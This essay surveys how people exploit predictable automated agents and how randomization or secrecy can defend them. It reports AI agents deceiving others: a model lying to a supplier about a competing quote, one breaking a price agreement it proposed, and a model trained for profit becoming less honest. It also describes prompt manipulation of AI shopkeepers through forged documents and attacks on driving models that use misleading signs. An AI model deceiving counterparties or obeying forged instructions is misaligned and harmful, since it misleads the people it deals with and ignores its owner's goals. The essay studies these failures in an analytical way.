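Filtering the camera image doesn't seem to help much. Sato and colleagues tested five standard ways of cleaning up an image before the software reads it. All of them could weaken the false markings, but only at settings that also made the car drive badly on normal roads. At settings that didn't impair normal driving, the markings still worked 99 to 100 percent of the time.

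Sato and colleagues considered it more promising to compare the camera with a source that the same trick doesn't affect, such as lidar or a detailed map that already contains the lanes. Lidar measures the surroundings with laser light and can pick out lane lines by how they reflect it. Robotaxis such as Waymo's use both sources, so they are probably harder to mislead with a false lane line than the cars in these tests, but this is an inference from their design. Ordinary cars mostly had neither when Sato and colleagues wrote, because a lidar sensor cost $4,000 or more and somebody has to keep the maps up to date. A map can also raise false alarms if the car is slightly wrong about its own position.

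Extra sensors won't get a car moving again after it has stopped for a real box or cone. Either the planning software has to determine whether the object is a reason to remain stopped, or a person has to step in.

Better training may make sign reading more reliable. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) trained small sign-reading models using a larger AI model that connects images with language. After this training, the small models correctly identified an altered speed limit sign in 12 of 16 photographs, up from 6. The test was small and used only one sign, and the researchers didn't try alterations designed to defeat the newly trained models.

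The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that certain patterns can make camera-based systems misjudge how far away an obstacle is. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions that researchers have also misled lane detection with projected images of lanes that don't exist.

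A car with an AI model that can read signs may also follow writing that isn't meant for it. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues used misleading signs to change the behavior of AI agents that steer cars and drones, including one real robotic vehicle. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model told to drive ahead turned right in an edited street scene because a billboard contained the words "turn right". In another scene, it ignored a "Road Closed" sign and drove on. A safeguard that first judges whether a sign is relevant corrected both mistakes, while refusing to act on any writing would have corrected only the first.

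### Whether anyone has profited

There seems to be no case on record of anyone making money by misleading a car with an altered sign or a false road marking. Tesla said in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in Tencent's report. Tesla has an interest in saying so, and a driver who crashed because of a false marking might never find out the cause. But prosecutors have found plenty of spoofers in financial markets, where a false order can earn money within seconds. A false road marking affects whichever car comes past next, and the person who made it still needs a way to profit from the car's mistake.

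Someone might alter road markings or signs to commit insurance fraud. People do stage crashes for money, and Rivers (2026), in *Staging 31 Big Rig Crashes Sends Man To Prison*, reports on a ringleader whose fake truck accidents brought in more than a million dollars. But a fraudster who wants a rich company's self-driving car to hit them can brake in front of it without altering the road. Police in Tempe, Arizona, accused a former operator of Waymo vehicles of doing this, according to KGUN 9. His assignment had ended nearly a year earlier, so a grudge may be a likelier motive than money. Investigators had video from the Waymo that ran into his car and from a second one nearby, which suggests why robotaxis are poor targets for this kind of fraud.

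Theft is another possibility. *Beyond Crash* (2026) studies how an attacker could divert a self-driving car to a destination of their choice. The physical test used a small model car, and nobody seems to have tried it on a real one. LAPD's *Suspect Arrested in Attempt Vehicle Theft of Fully Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service Vehicle* (2024) describes a much simpler attempted theft. A man got into the driver's seat of a Waymo after it had dropped off a passenger, but couldn't get it to drive. A Waymo representative told him over the car's speaker to get out, and then called the police.

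The closest thing to a case of blocking a competitor is in Denver, where Waymo began offering rides in September 2026. A man in a Toyota Corolla has been stopping its cars, trapping them with traffic cones and throwing eggs at them. The cones work as a false signal because the cars treat them as marking a closed area. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, the Corolla is registered to a company that provides cars for drivers of Lyft, a Waymo competitor.

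If the man drives for Lyft and wants Waymo's passengers, this is exploitation in the full sense. But nobody has identified him, and his motive is unknown. He would win very little business this way, since the passengers of a stranded Waymo could go to any driver in the city, and he wouldn't need eggs to strand the car. Anger at driverless taxis seems more likely. Waymo put its total costs at about $2,000.

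The district attorney's office isn't pressing charges because it found no damage and so doesn't believe he committed a crime. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that by December 3, police had linked him to about 30 incidents and still weren't sure whether they could charge him.

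## Trials of AI agents that buy, sell and bargain

People can mislead an AI agent that runs a shop just by talking to it, whereas someone who wants to mislead a car with a false sign needs to know what its software responds to. Such agents use a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to reply to whatever people write. The agent's owner instructs it in ordinary words, for example to make a profit, and connects it to tools for sending messages, changing prices or making payments.

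Timber Hill's program moved its prices after every trade because a programmer had given it that rule, but a language model has no programmed rule to lower the price when a customer complains. Its reply depends on its training, its instructions and the conversation so far, and since it usually picks its words partly at random, it may refuse a request one day and grant it the next. But it has tendencies that outsiders can learn, such as agreeing with people, treating their claims as true or accepting the first offer. It is a rule-bound agent in the looser sense that outsiders can predict roughly how often it will give in, though not when.

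That is enough for a customer who can keep asking. If an agent grants a request for a free item 5 percent of the time, someone who asks 50 times gets at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent

Real attempts aren't independent like this, since the agent may have a record of the earlier ones. But a customer who is refused loses only a minute, while a pedestrian who misjudges a car may be seriously injured.

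### Claude as a shopkeeper

In spring 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. People from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves. Claudius had instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

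According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the AI shopkeeper Claudius lost money. Customers talked it into numerous discount codes, and many others then used those discounts to get their own prices reduced after the fact. It also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the point of a 25 percent employee discount when nearly every customer was an employee, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

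Some of the losses had little to do with exploitation. The steepest fall in the shop's value came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. It had quoted prices without doing any research, and a customer who accepted one wasn't necessarily counting on the mistake. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius also missed an easy profit by only promising to keep the request in mind.

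Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests. That seems likely, because an assistant works for the person in the chat and is usually right to agree with them, but in the shop that person was the other party to the deal.

### The second phase

A follow-up with the same title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes the results of a changed setup. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the older model. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, look up prices with a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. It also had to check the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product, which led to higher prices and longer waits. Anthropic counts such procedures among the most effective changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

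Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. The number of discounts then fell by about 80 percent, and the number of items given away fell by half. But Seymour denied over a hundred requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of Seymour. Both agents ran on the same model, so a customer who could persuade one could probably persuade the other.

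The second phase doesn't show how much the newer models helped, because the tools, procedures and customers' behavior changed too. Anthropic says its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals and had moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. One offered a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

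### Seventy journalists

Anthropic then let The Wall Street Journal's newsroom test both versions. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, described the test in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima carried. With the first version, one reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it made everything free for what was meant to be a day. A colleague then accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods, and it cut all prices to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and gave it away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

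The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour, rejected price cuts for a while. Then the first reporter sent Claudius a forged company document and the minutes of an invented board meeting, which had supposedly suspended Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales. Seymour accepted this after some discussion with Claudius, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long message history had made it harder for the model to keep track of its goals. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer safeguards than the one ordinary users get.

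Asking repeatedly for a discount is ordinary haggling, but the forged minutes were a false statement that changed what the recipient did. Judge Clarke found no such statement in the Peraire-Bueno case. A customer who did this to a real shop, without being invited to test it, could probably be charged with fraud.

Project Vend involved real goods and losses, and customers found ways to get free things that the designers of a simulation would be unlikely to think of. But it covered only a few small shops, and newer models have replaced all the ones it used. Many customers were also trying to make the agent fail, and the journalists had been invited to do so. So we can't use the losses to estimate what an ordinary shop would lose.

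Andon Market, a store in San Francisco, is the closest of these trials to an ordinary shop. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs now has AI agents running whole stores and cafés, with people doing the physical work. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, a staff member at Andon Market said that customers most consistently barter with the agent, Luna, and ask for discounts. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* mentions a customer who offered to make a YouTube video about the store in exchange for a discount and left with a free sweatshirt. This may have been a fair trade, since a video could be worth more to the store than a sweatshirt. People who visit a shop because an AI runs it are probably keener to test it than ordinary shoppers.

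### A simulated market of agents

Unlike Project Vend, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) had AIs on both sides of each sale. The team, mostly from Microsoft, built a simulated market in which assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for businesses. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors, and all the data were invented. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Assistants could search for businesses, message them, receive proposals and pay.

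Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The researchers scored a purchase as

value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer wanted and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. If the dishes cost $20 on average, the right meal is worth $40. Buying it for $18 scores 22, but paying $18 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating scores −18.

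The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, along with smaller ones that anyone can download. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they were given the three best-matching businesses. When the assistants had to search for themselves, going from 3 search results to 100 cut customers' total score by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

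Bansal and colleagues think this is partly because the assistants tend to take the first proposal they get. Depending on the model and the market, assistants chose the first proposal 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100 percent in some conditions. The tendency was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent.

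A business can profit from this preference for the first proposal without lying, by answering faster than its competitors. The researchers worry that businesses would then invest in speed instead of better prices or quality. The customer loses only when a later offer would have been better. In a companion test of search order, the three businesses were identical, and if they were also identical here, the customer lost nothing by taking the first offer. An owner could probably reduce the problem by making the agent collect several offers before it pays, since fixed procedures of that kind helped Claudius.

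The researchers also let some businesses put misleading claims in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented reviews, or warnings that competitors' food might be contaminated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the claims well. GPT-4o and two small models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, paid more to the businesses that made them. Fake awards and reviews worked especially well on the small models, although both models came out after GPT-4.1. An agent's resistance therefore seems to depend more on the model's capability than on how new it is.

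No participant in this market learned from experience, and the researchers chose the misleading claims themselves. The results therefore show which tricks would work on these agents, but not whether businesses would discover them. Real businesses would have a strong incentive to look for such tricks, because one that works on one copy of a popular model should work on the assistants of everyone who uses that model.

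### Fake deals and hidden prices

Agents still fell for bad offers in 2026. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) tested nine models on Christmas shopping across 6,156 runs. They bought an obviously fake deal in 37 percent of the runs. Only Claude Opus never bought it, which shows that a current model could recognize the deal. If every model did the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42 percent of the time on average. The test was for a marketing publication, and what counts as obviously fake is a matter of judgment.

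Sellers may be able to exploit shopping agents without faking anything. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University with eight language models in a simulated shop. The models were less likely to pick the lowest price per unit when their instructions were vague and looking at the product details carried an artificial cost. A seller could exploit this by showing an attractive total price and leaving the package size for the details page. Customers can reduce the risk from vague instructions by telling the agent exactly what to look for.

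### Bargaining with an extreme first offer

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over groceries. Knowing the most a buyer would pay put sellers at a disadvantage, though it should have helped them. If a seller can get $1 for a bag of rice elsewhere and a buyer can get one elsewhere for $2, any price in between leaves both better off, and they have $1 of gain to divide. In each of up to six rounds, both agents named a price at the same time and could send a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded halfway between the two.

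The researchers varied who knew the other side's limit. An agent that didn't know the exact limit received only a range for it. Each model played both buyer and seller, with 80 trials per condition. The table gives the share of the possible gain that went to the buyer.

| Model | Both know | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9% | 70.1% | 31.8% |
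| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.4% | 69.4% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.3% | 66.1% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1% | 59.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.1% | 58.3% | 34.5% |

With every model, the agent that knew less did better. Miceli-Barone and colleagues traced this to the opening offers. In about two thirds of the trials, the uninformed agent opened with a price beyond the other side's limit, presumably because it didn't know what that limit was. The informed agent opened less aggressively and conceded more. It often misled the uninformed agent about its own limit, and the uninformed agent tended slightly to believe it, but this gained the informed agent nothing.

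In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found something similar in negotiations over several issues at once. Their agents accurately worked out what the other side cared about but didn't use it to get a better deal, and the opening offers largely determined the result. Sellers were also more accommodating than buyers.

A person who knew this could open with an extreme price and wait for the agent to come closer. People do this to each other too, but someone bargaining with a widely used model could find out in advance how well it works. Neither experiment directly tested whether people could exploit an agent this way, because language models played both sides. GPT-5.5 showed no clear improvement over the older GPT-5.2. It gave up less as an informed seller, but slightly more as an informed buyer.

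Companies could train their agents to bargain harder. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for profit. It got better deals and became less honest. When they trained the buyer and the seller together, the seller came out ahead, and the two agents' total gain was smaller than before the training.

### Stronger agents against weaker ones

If more capable models bargain better, people whose agents run on weaker models may lose out. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a budget of $100. Their agents then negotiated on their own and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Every agent in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In two parallel markets, whose deals nobody carried out, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller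 Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are 12 to 13 percent of the average price, which was about $20. One buyer's agent paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

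The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, against 4.05 for deals made by Opus, on a scale where 4 is balanced. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. This isn't quite exploitation, because nobody set out to use a known weakness of Haiku. But a company could do so deliberately, and its customers might not complain.

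Stronger models also did better in simulated supply-chain negotiations, where *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that they captured more of the possible gain and were better at avoiding contracts that would lose them money. So a newer, stronger model will probably be harder to talk into a bad deal, though the bargaining results above suggest that it will keep some of the same habits.

Newer models can also exploit others. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an Andon Labs simulation in which a model runs a vending business for a year and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in one run, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no such deception by Claude Opus 4.8, but that model also did worse at running the business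 than earlier ones.

In another simulation, three models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Any competitor that kept to the agreement would have lost customers to GPT-5.6 Sol.

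## Randomizing or hiding the rule

People who talk an AI shopkeeper into a discount, pull out in front of a robotaxi or provoke a trading program all rely on predicting how the agent will respond. An owner can prevent this by making the agent choose at random, or by hiding its rule, identity or state from people who might exploit that information. Police, stock exchanges and tax offices use these defenses, but both are harder to use on the road.

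### Checkpoints at an airport

In August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals the dog teams should patrol. By January 2009, officers at these checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles, according to *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010).

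The police can't cover every road at once, and an attacker can watch them for months before choosing a day. ARMOR's designers therefore assumed that attackers know the odds of a checkpoint on each road, but not where the officers will be on a given day. This is a commitment to odds, like the one that raised Row's payoff in the two-by-two game.

An example with made-up payoffs shows why random checks can still protect when attackers know the odds. Suppose the police have one checkpoint to cover two roads. An attacker gains 30 by getting through on Road A, which leads to a busy terminal, or 10 by getting through on Road B, and loses 10 if caught on either.

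| Police policy | Attacker's average on Road A | Attacker's average on Road B |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate daily between A and B | 30, by coming on a B day | 10, by coming on an A day |
| Toss a coin each day | 10 | 0 |
| Choose A two days in three, at random | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Under the last policy, an attacker who knew the odds would still average only 3.3, and could do better only by knowing that day's draw. The police couldn't improve on this with one checkpoint, because guarding A more often would make B the better target. If they averaged slightly more than 1.25 checkpoints a day, they could cover A just over three quarters of the time and B just over half, and the attacker would do better by not attacking.

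People are bad at producing unpredictable schedules by hand. The airport police used to rotate their checkpoints with some random changes, but researchers who examined the old schedules found that no checkpoint stayed in place two days in a row. Anyone who saw a checkpoint one day therefore knew that road would have none the next. In simulations, attackers who watched for up to 100 days and looked for simple patterns did better against schedules like these than against ARMOR's.

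Jain and colleagues also compared ARMOR's odds with a plan that treats all terminals alike. Three dog teams assigned by ARMOR's odds scored 1.11 on average, while six teams spread evenly scored −1.47. But they scored both plans with the payoffs that ARMOR optimizes, so ARMOR was bound to do well. The result depends on whether those payoffs match what real attackers want.

The evidence from the airport itself is mostly expert opinion. Outside security specialists called ARMOR a key part of the airport's defenses, and officers who could have changed its schedules chose not to. Attacks on airports are so rare that nobody could measure ARMOR's effect by counting them.

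One clear advantage of the checkpoints is that an innocent driver loses a few minutes while a smuggler loses far more, so the police can carry out the threat every day without doing much harm to innocent people.

### Auctions that end at a random moment

Many stock exchanges end the day with an auction. A program collects orders for several minutes, then finds the single price at which the most shares can trade. If the auction always ends at the same second, the program is a rule-bound agent that a trader can exploit by submitting an order last.

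Hong Kong's exchange ran such an auction from May 2008 to March 2009, with a deadline of exactly 4:10 p.m. On March 9, 2009, shares in the bank HSBC stayed between 37 and 38 Hong Kong dollars for most of the auction. Two seconds before the deadline, someone entered an order to sell more than 4.7 million shares, and the price closed at 33. The next morning it opened at 37.25.

Selling that cheaply can make sense because many financial contracts in Hong Kong pay out according to a share's closing price, so a trader can lose money on the shares and make more on the contracts. Suen and Wan (2010), in *Sniping to Manipulate Closing Prices in Call Auctions*, examined 39 of the exchange's largest companies and found that sudden last-second price changes were more likely on days when one type of these contracts expired, and that prices tended to recover the next morning. Even so, the auction's closing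 prices were on average more informative than those from the exchange's usual method, which took the median of five prices from the last minute of ordinary trading.

Suen and Wan blame the fixed deadline, which left other traders no time to respond, and the wide price limits, which let traders place orders at anywhere from a ninth of the current price to nine times that price.

The exchange brought the auction back on July 25, 2016. HKEX, the company that runs the exchange, announced that the auction would now close at a random moment between 4:08 and 4:10 p.m. If every moment in those two minutes is equally likely, a manipulator who knows the rule and sends an order five seconds before 4:10 still has only about a 4 percent chance (5 in 120) of finding the auction open. An order placed just before 4:08 is certain to count, but other traders then have a minute on average to notice the odd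 price and trade against it.

We can't tell from Hong Kong's experience how much of the improvement came from the random ending, because the exchange made other changes at the same time. South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong's relaunched closing auction session avoids chaos* mentions a new price cap of 5 percent, which by itself would have prevented HSBC's fall of more than 10 percent. The exchange also restricted changes to orders, according to Markets Media's *Hong Kong starts closing auction*.

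The best evidence for random endings comes from *Does Random Auction Ending Curb Stock Price Manipulation?* (Lin, Michayluk and Zou, 2023), which studied three stock markets that introduced them. Sudden price jumps at the end of the auction became less likely, and prices became less volatile. On the one exchange that provided order data, traders also changed when they placed and withdrew orders, as expected if the fixed deadline had attracted them. Price jumps are only a possible sign of manipulation, though, since honest traders in a hurry can also cause them.

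The model in *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) also supports this. In it, a strategic trader sends orders earlier if the auction ends at a random time or if the fee is higher for later arrivals. According to the paper, London's exchange adds a random period of 30 seconds to its opening and closing auctions. Honest traders lose little from a random ending, since anyone who wants the closing price can send the order early.

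### Why a car can't do the same

A car meant to deter people through randomness must occasionally carry out its threat, as the airport police do. In the crosswalk example, a 0.1 percent chance of not yielding was enough to deter a pedestrian who weighs the risk, but most of the people the car hit would be ones who don't.

Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, has proposed a narrower version. In *How's how robocars might drive in the most chaotic of cities* (Templeton, 2019), a car would sometimes refuse to yield, but only if it had no passengers, the other party was also a vehicle, and the law was clearly on the car's side. It would brake enough to make the collision minor but not enough to avoid it. Templeton thinks drivers who expected a small crash one time in 100 would stop cutting in.

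Drivers would stop cutting in at much lower odds of a crash if they calculated the expected cost. Suppose cutting in saves ten seconds, worth 10 cents to someone who values their time at $36 an hour, and a dented fender costs $3,000. Cutting in is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of a crash reaches one in 30,000. But almost nobody would experience a refusal that rare or hear about one from a friend, so the company would have to advertise that its cars sometimes crash on purpose. It would be hard to get the public to accept that, even with a good explanation.

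Blame is a further problem. When a human driver hits someone who cut in, nobody can prove that the driver could have stopped, so the person who cut in usually gets the blame. A self-driving car's logs show whether it could have stopped. Templeton thinks the law should give the machine the same benefit of the doubt as a person, and that it might change to allow this. A commenter on his article replied that knowingly causing an avoidable crash is illegal, and that using it to teach other drivers a lesson is vigilante justice. The commenter has the better argument, because people get the benefit of the doubt when there is some doubt, and here the owner would have planned the collision. Templeton also concedes that the car can't tell whether there are children in the other vehicle.

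Randomness also makes the car harder to test. Suppose a planner makes a wrong choice in a certain situation one time in 500. An engineer who replays the situation 100 times has a probability of

0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 82 percent

of never seeing the mistake, whereas a planner that always responds in the same way would show it on the first try. Engineers can reduce this problem by recording the random draws, so that they can repeat any decision exactly. But no record can rescue the kind of safety proof that Mobileye offers. A proof that the car never hits the vehicle in front can't cover a car that is meant to do so occasionally.

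### Milder randomness

A car could also vary its speed or its waiting time without risking a collision. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, put the step-by-step model of Fox and colleagues into a real vehicle. Each of 27 volunteers crossed its path 20 times. When the car and the volunteer were about to reach the same spot at the same time, the car randomly selected full or half speed, with probabilities set by the model. It became more likely to slow down as they got closer, but was never certain to.

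The safety rules made the encounter very tame. The car moved at no more than 0.2 meters a second, the volunteers had to take tiny steps to match it, and a passenger held a switch that stopped the motors when released. Pedestrians won 57 percent of the contests. That figure is weak evidence about deterrence, because the experimenter started the car closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, which pushes the results toward an even split. The experiment also didn't include a car that always yielded, so there was no baseline for comparison.

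The volunteers behaved as if a collision were as bad as losing about three seconds. Soni and Fox think the volunteers may have been avoiding an uncomfortably close car, or trusting the passenger to stop it. If the first explanation is right, a car could discourage people just by coming close, without hitting anyone. But the passenger had to make three emergency stops, and the people involved admitted that they had been testing the passenger on purpose and said they wouldn't have been so aggressive without this protection. The car chose at random, so they exploited the passenger's predictable response instead. A robotaxi that negotiates at random but always brakes in an emergency would have the same weakness.

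No one seems to have tested whether varying waiting times deters exploitation. In virtual-reality experiments, self-driving cars typically keep a set speed or slow down along a fixed curve, according to *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024). Seven of the studies it covers varied how the car drove, but they did so to learn how pedestrians interpret the car's intentions.

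There is a reason to expect little from them. A car that waits between one and four seconds at a stop sign before moving off is harder to time, but it still brakes for someone who pulls out, so that person still goes first. To deter them, the delay would have to fall on them, and it would have to happen often. If pulling out saves g seconds and the car responds with a delay of D seconds at odds q, pulling out stops paying only when

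q × D > g

If exploiting the car saves someone five seconds and being blocked delays them by 20, the probability q that the car blocks the road must be above one in four to deter them. Small penalties deter people only if they are likely, and a car that blocks the road that often also delays its own passengers and everyone behind it.

### Unmarked cars

The simplest way to hide which cars follow automated rules is to make self-driving cars look like any other. *Volvo Fears Human Drivers Will Bully Driverless Cars* (Hsu, 2016) reported that Volvo planned to test 100 unmarked self-driving cars on London's main roads from 2018. Erik Coelingh, a senior engineer at Volvo, expected drivers to brake hard in front of marked cars or get in their way. According to Car Keys' *Britain's self-driving Volvos will be unmarked to avoid being bullied*, he said he didn't know how strongly people would react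 and that marking only some of the cars would make an interesting comparison. Volvo chose to leave them all unmarked "to be on the safe side."

The experiment for the US road safety regulator later made roughly this comparison in Maryland and found no clear increase in close cut-ins when the car had "self-driving" signs. Volvo's worry was reasonable, but this experiment, the best test of it on public roads, didn't confirm it.

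An unmarked self-driving car also passes for an ordinary one only while it drives like other cars. Regular commuters will notice if it leaves long gaps and waits at every stop sign, and sensors on the roof reveal it sooner. Hiding the automation withholds useful information from people who don't want to exploit it. A pedestrian who looks for eye contact with the person in the driver's seat may not realize that this person isn't driving.

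In *Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022), a survey led from University College London, 86 percent of 4,860 people questioned in Britain at the end of 2021 agreed that "it must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself." Only 46 percent of 80 experts, recruited through contacts and online forums, agreed. The statement mentions no drawback of labels, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding demands, so public support might fall if the question mentioned that people could bully labeled vehicles. It would have to fall by 36 points to lose its majority.

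Besides labels, most respondents to the survey wanted other things that make a self-driving car easier to exploit. 77 percent wanted self-driving cars to drive more cautiously than people do, and 68 percent wanted companies to publish full details of how their AI systems work, while 12 percent preferred to let companies keep those details private.

Wanting labels and published details is still sensible. A label helps a cyclist who wonders whether a wave will work, and published details help a crash investigator. Companies could label the car but keep some of its settings private, such as the exact gap at which it gives way. People then couldn't look those settings up, but those who drive past the car every day could still learn them from experience.

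### Hidden and split orders

Secrecy is easier to keep in a market, where nobody can see who is trading. Many exchanges let traders place iceberg orders, which show only part of the quantity for sale. When buyers have taken the visible part, the exchange displays the next part. Suppose other people want to buy 1,000 shares and sell 500, so the simple measure of balance in the order book, (B − S) / (B + S), is 0.33. If a trader openly adds 10,000 shares for sale, the measure falls to −0.83, and programs that follow it will predict a fall in price. If only 500 of the 10,000 are visible, the measure falls only to zero.

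This also leaves other people with a wrong idea of supply, but the visible shares really are for sale, unlike a spoofer's.

A trader can get the same protection by splitting a large order into many small ones over a day, the practice Judge Webster defended in the Timber Hill case. If the small orders are all the same size and arrive at regular intervals, others can learn the new pattern, so trading programs often vary the size and timing at random. Hiding a schedule also seems to have saved index funds money.

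Hiding orders has drawbacks too. Exchanges commonly put the hidden part of an order behind visible orders at the same price, so its owner may wait longer to trade. Someone who would have bought all 10,000 shares may never learn that they were for sale. And if many traders hide their orders, everyone learns less from the order book, as in the simulations where hiding more prices ended the spoofing but left honest traders worse off. The Korean exchange's change to its published totals also kept information secret, but with smaller drawbacks.

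### Secret scoring rules

Governments also keep rules secret so that people can't game them. The US Internal Revenue Service uses computer scores to help choose which tax returns to audit, and it doesn't publish the scoring formula. US law allows the agency to withhold its standards for choosing returns if publishing them would seriously harm enforcement.

Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, in *The Algorithm Game* (2018), describe such systems as a series of moves and countermoves. An algorithm estimates something hard to measure, such as whether a person will repay a loan, from signs that are easier to measure. People change those signs to get a better result, and the algorithm's owner adjusts the rule. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that the law affects how much each side does this, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal freedom. On this view, secrecy is one of several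 countermoves, and is right in some cases but not others.

Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg are more skeptical, arguing in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that people can game a published rule only in a fairly narrow set of cases. The rule has to depend on something only loosely connected to what the decision-maker cares about, and people have to be able to change that thing without changing what matters.

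Secrecy protects some rules, but others work better when published. Suppose a tax office audits everyone who claims more than $5,000 for a home office. If it publishes this rule, cheats will claim $4,999. Now suppose it audits everyone whose reported wages differ from what their employer reported. If it publishes that rule, people will report their wages correctly, which is what the office wants.

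Cofone and Strandburg also warn that decision-makers have reasons to exaggerate the danger of gaming, since secrecy spares them criticism. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine records from several agencies and flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. It kept the risk model secret, partly because people might change their behavior if they knew how it worked. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, in part because the system wasn't transparent enough for anyone to check.

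Even when a rule is kept secret, some people can learn more about it than others. An accountant who prepares thousands of tax returns can see which ones lead to audits, while someone who files only their own can't. Former employees know even more. If the aim is to treat people equally, a secret rule that only professionals can work out may be worse than a published one.

A government can answer some of these objections without making the rule public. It can show the rule to a court or an independent auditor, who can look for errors and discrimination. It can publish which factors count without publishing the exact cutoffs, and change the cutoffs every year so that what professionals have learned goes out of date. These measures would have met part of the objection to SyRI, but they don't help someone who has to decide whether to contest a decision without knowing the reason for it.

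### When each defense works

How well randomization works depends on how much people lose when an attempt fails. An attacker at an airport loses a great deal if the police catch them, so a moderate chance of being caught is enough to deter them. Customers of an AI shopkeeper lose almost nothing by asking again, so randomness only delays them unless the owner limits the number of requests or makes a refusal final.

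The owner also has to be willing to carry out the threat, and it should fall mainly on people trying to exploit the agent. Random audits, checkpoints and auction endings meet these conditions reasonably well, but a car that sometimes doesn't brake meets neither. Finally, no predictable safeguard should override the random choice, as the passenger with the stop switch did for Soni and Fox's car.

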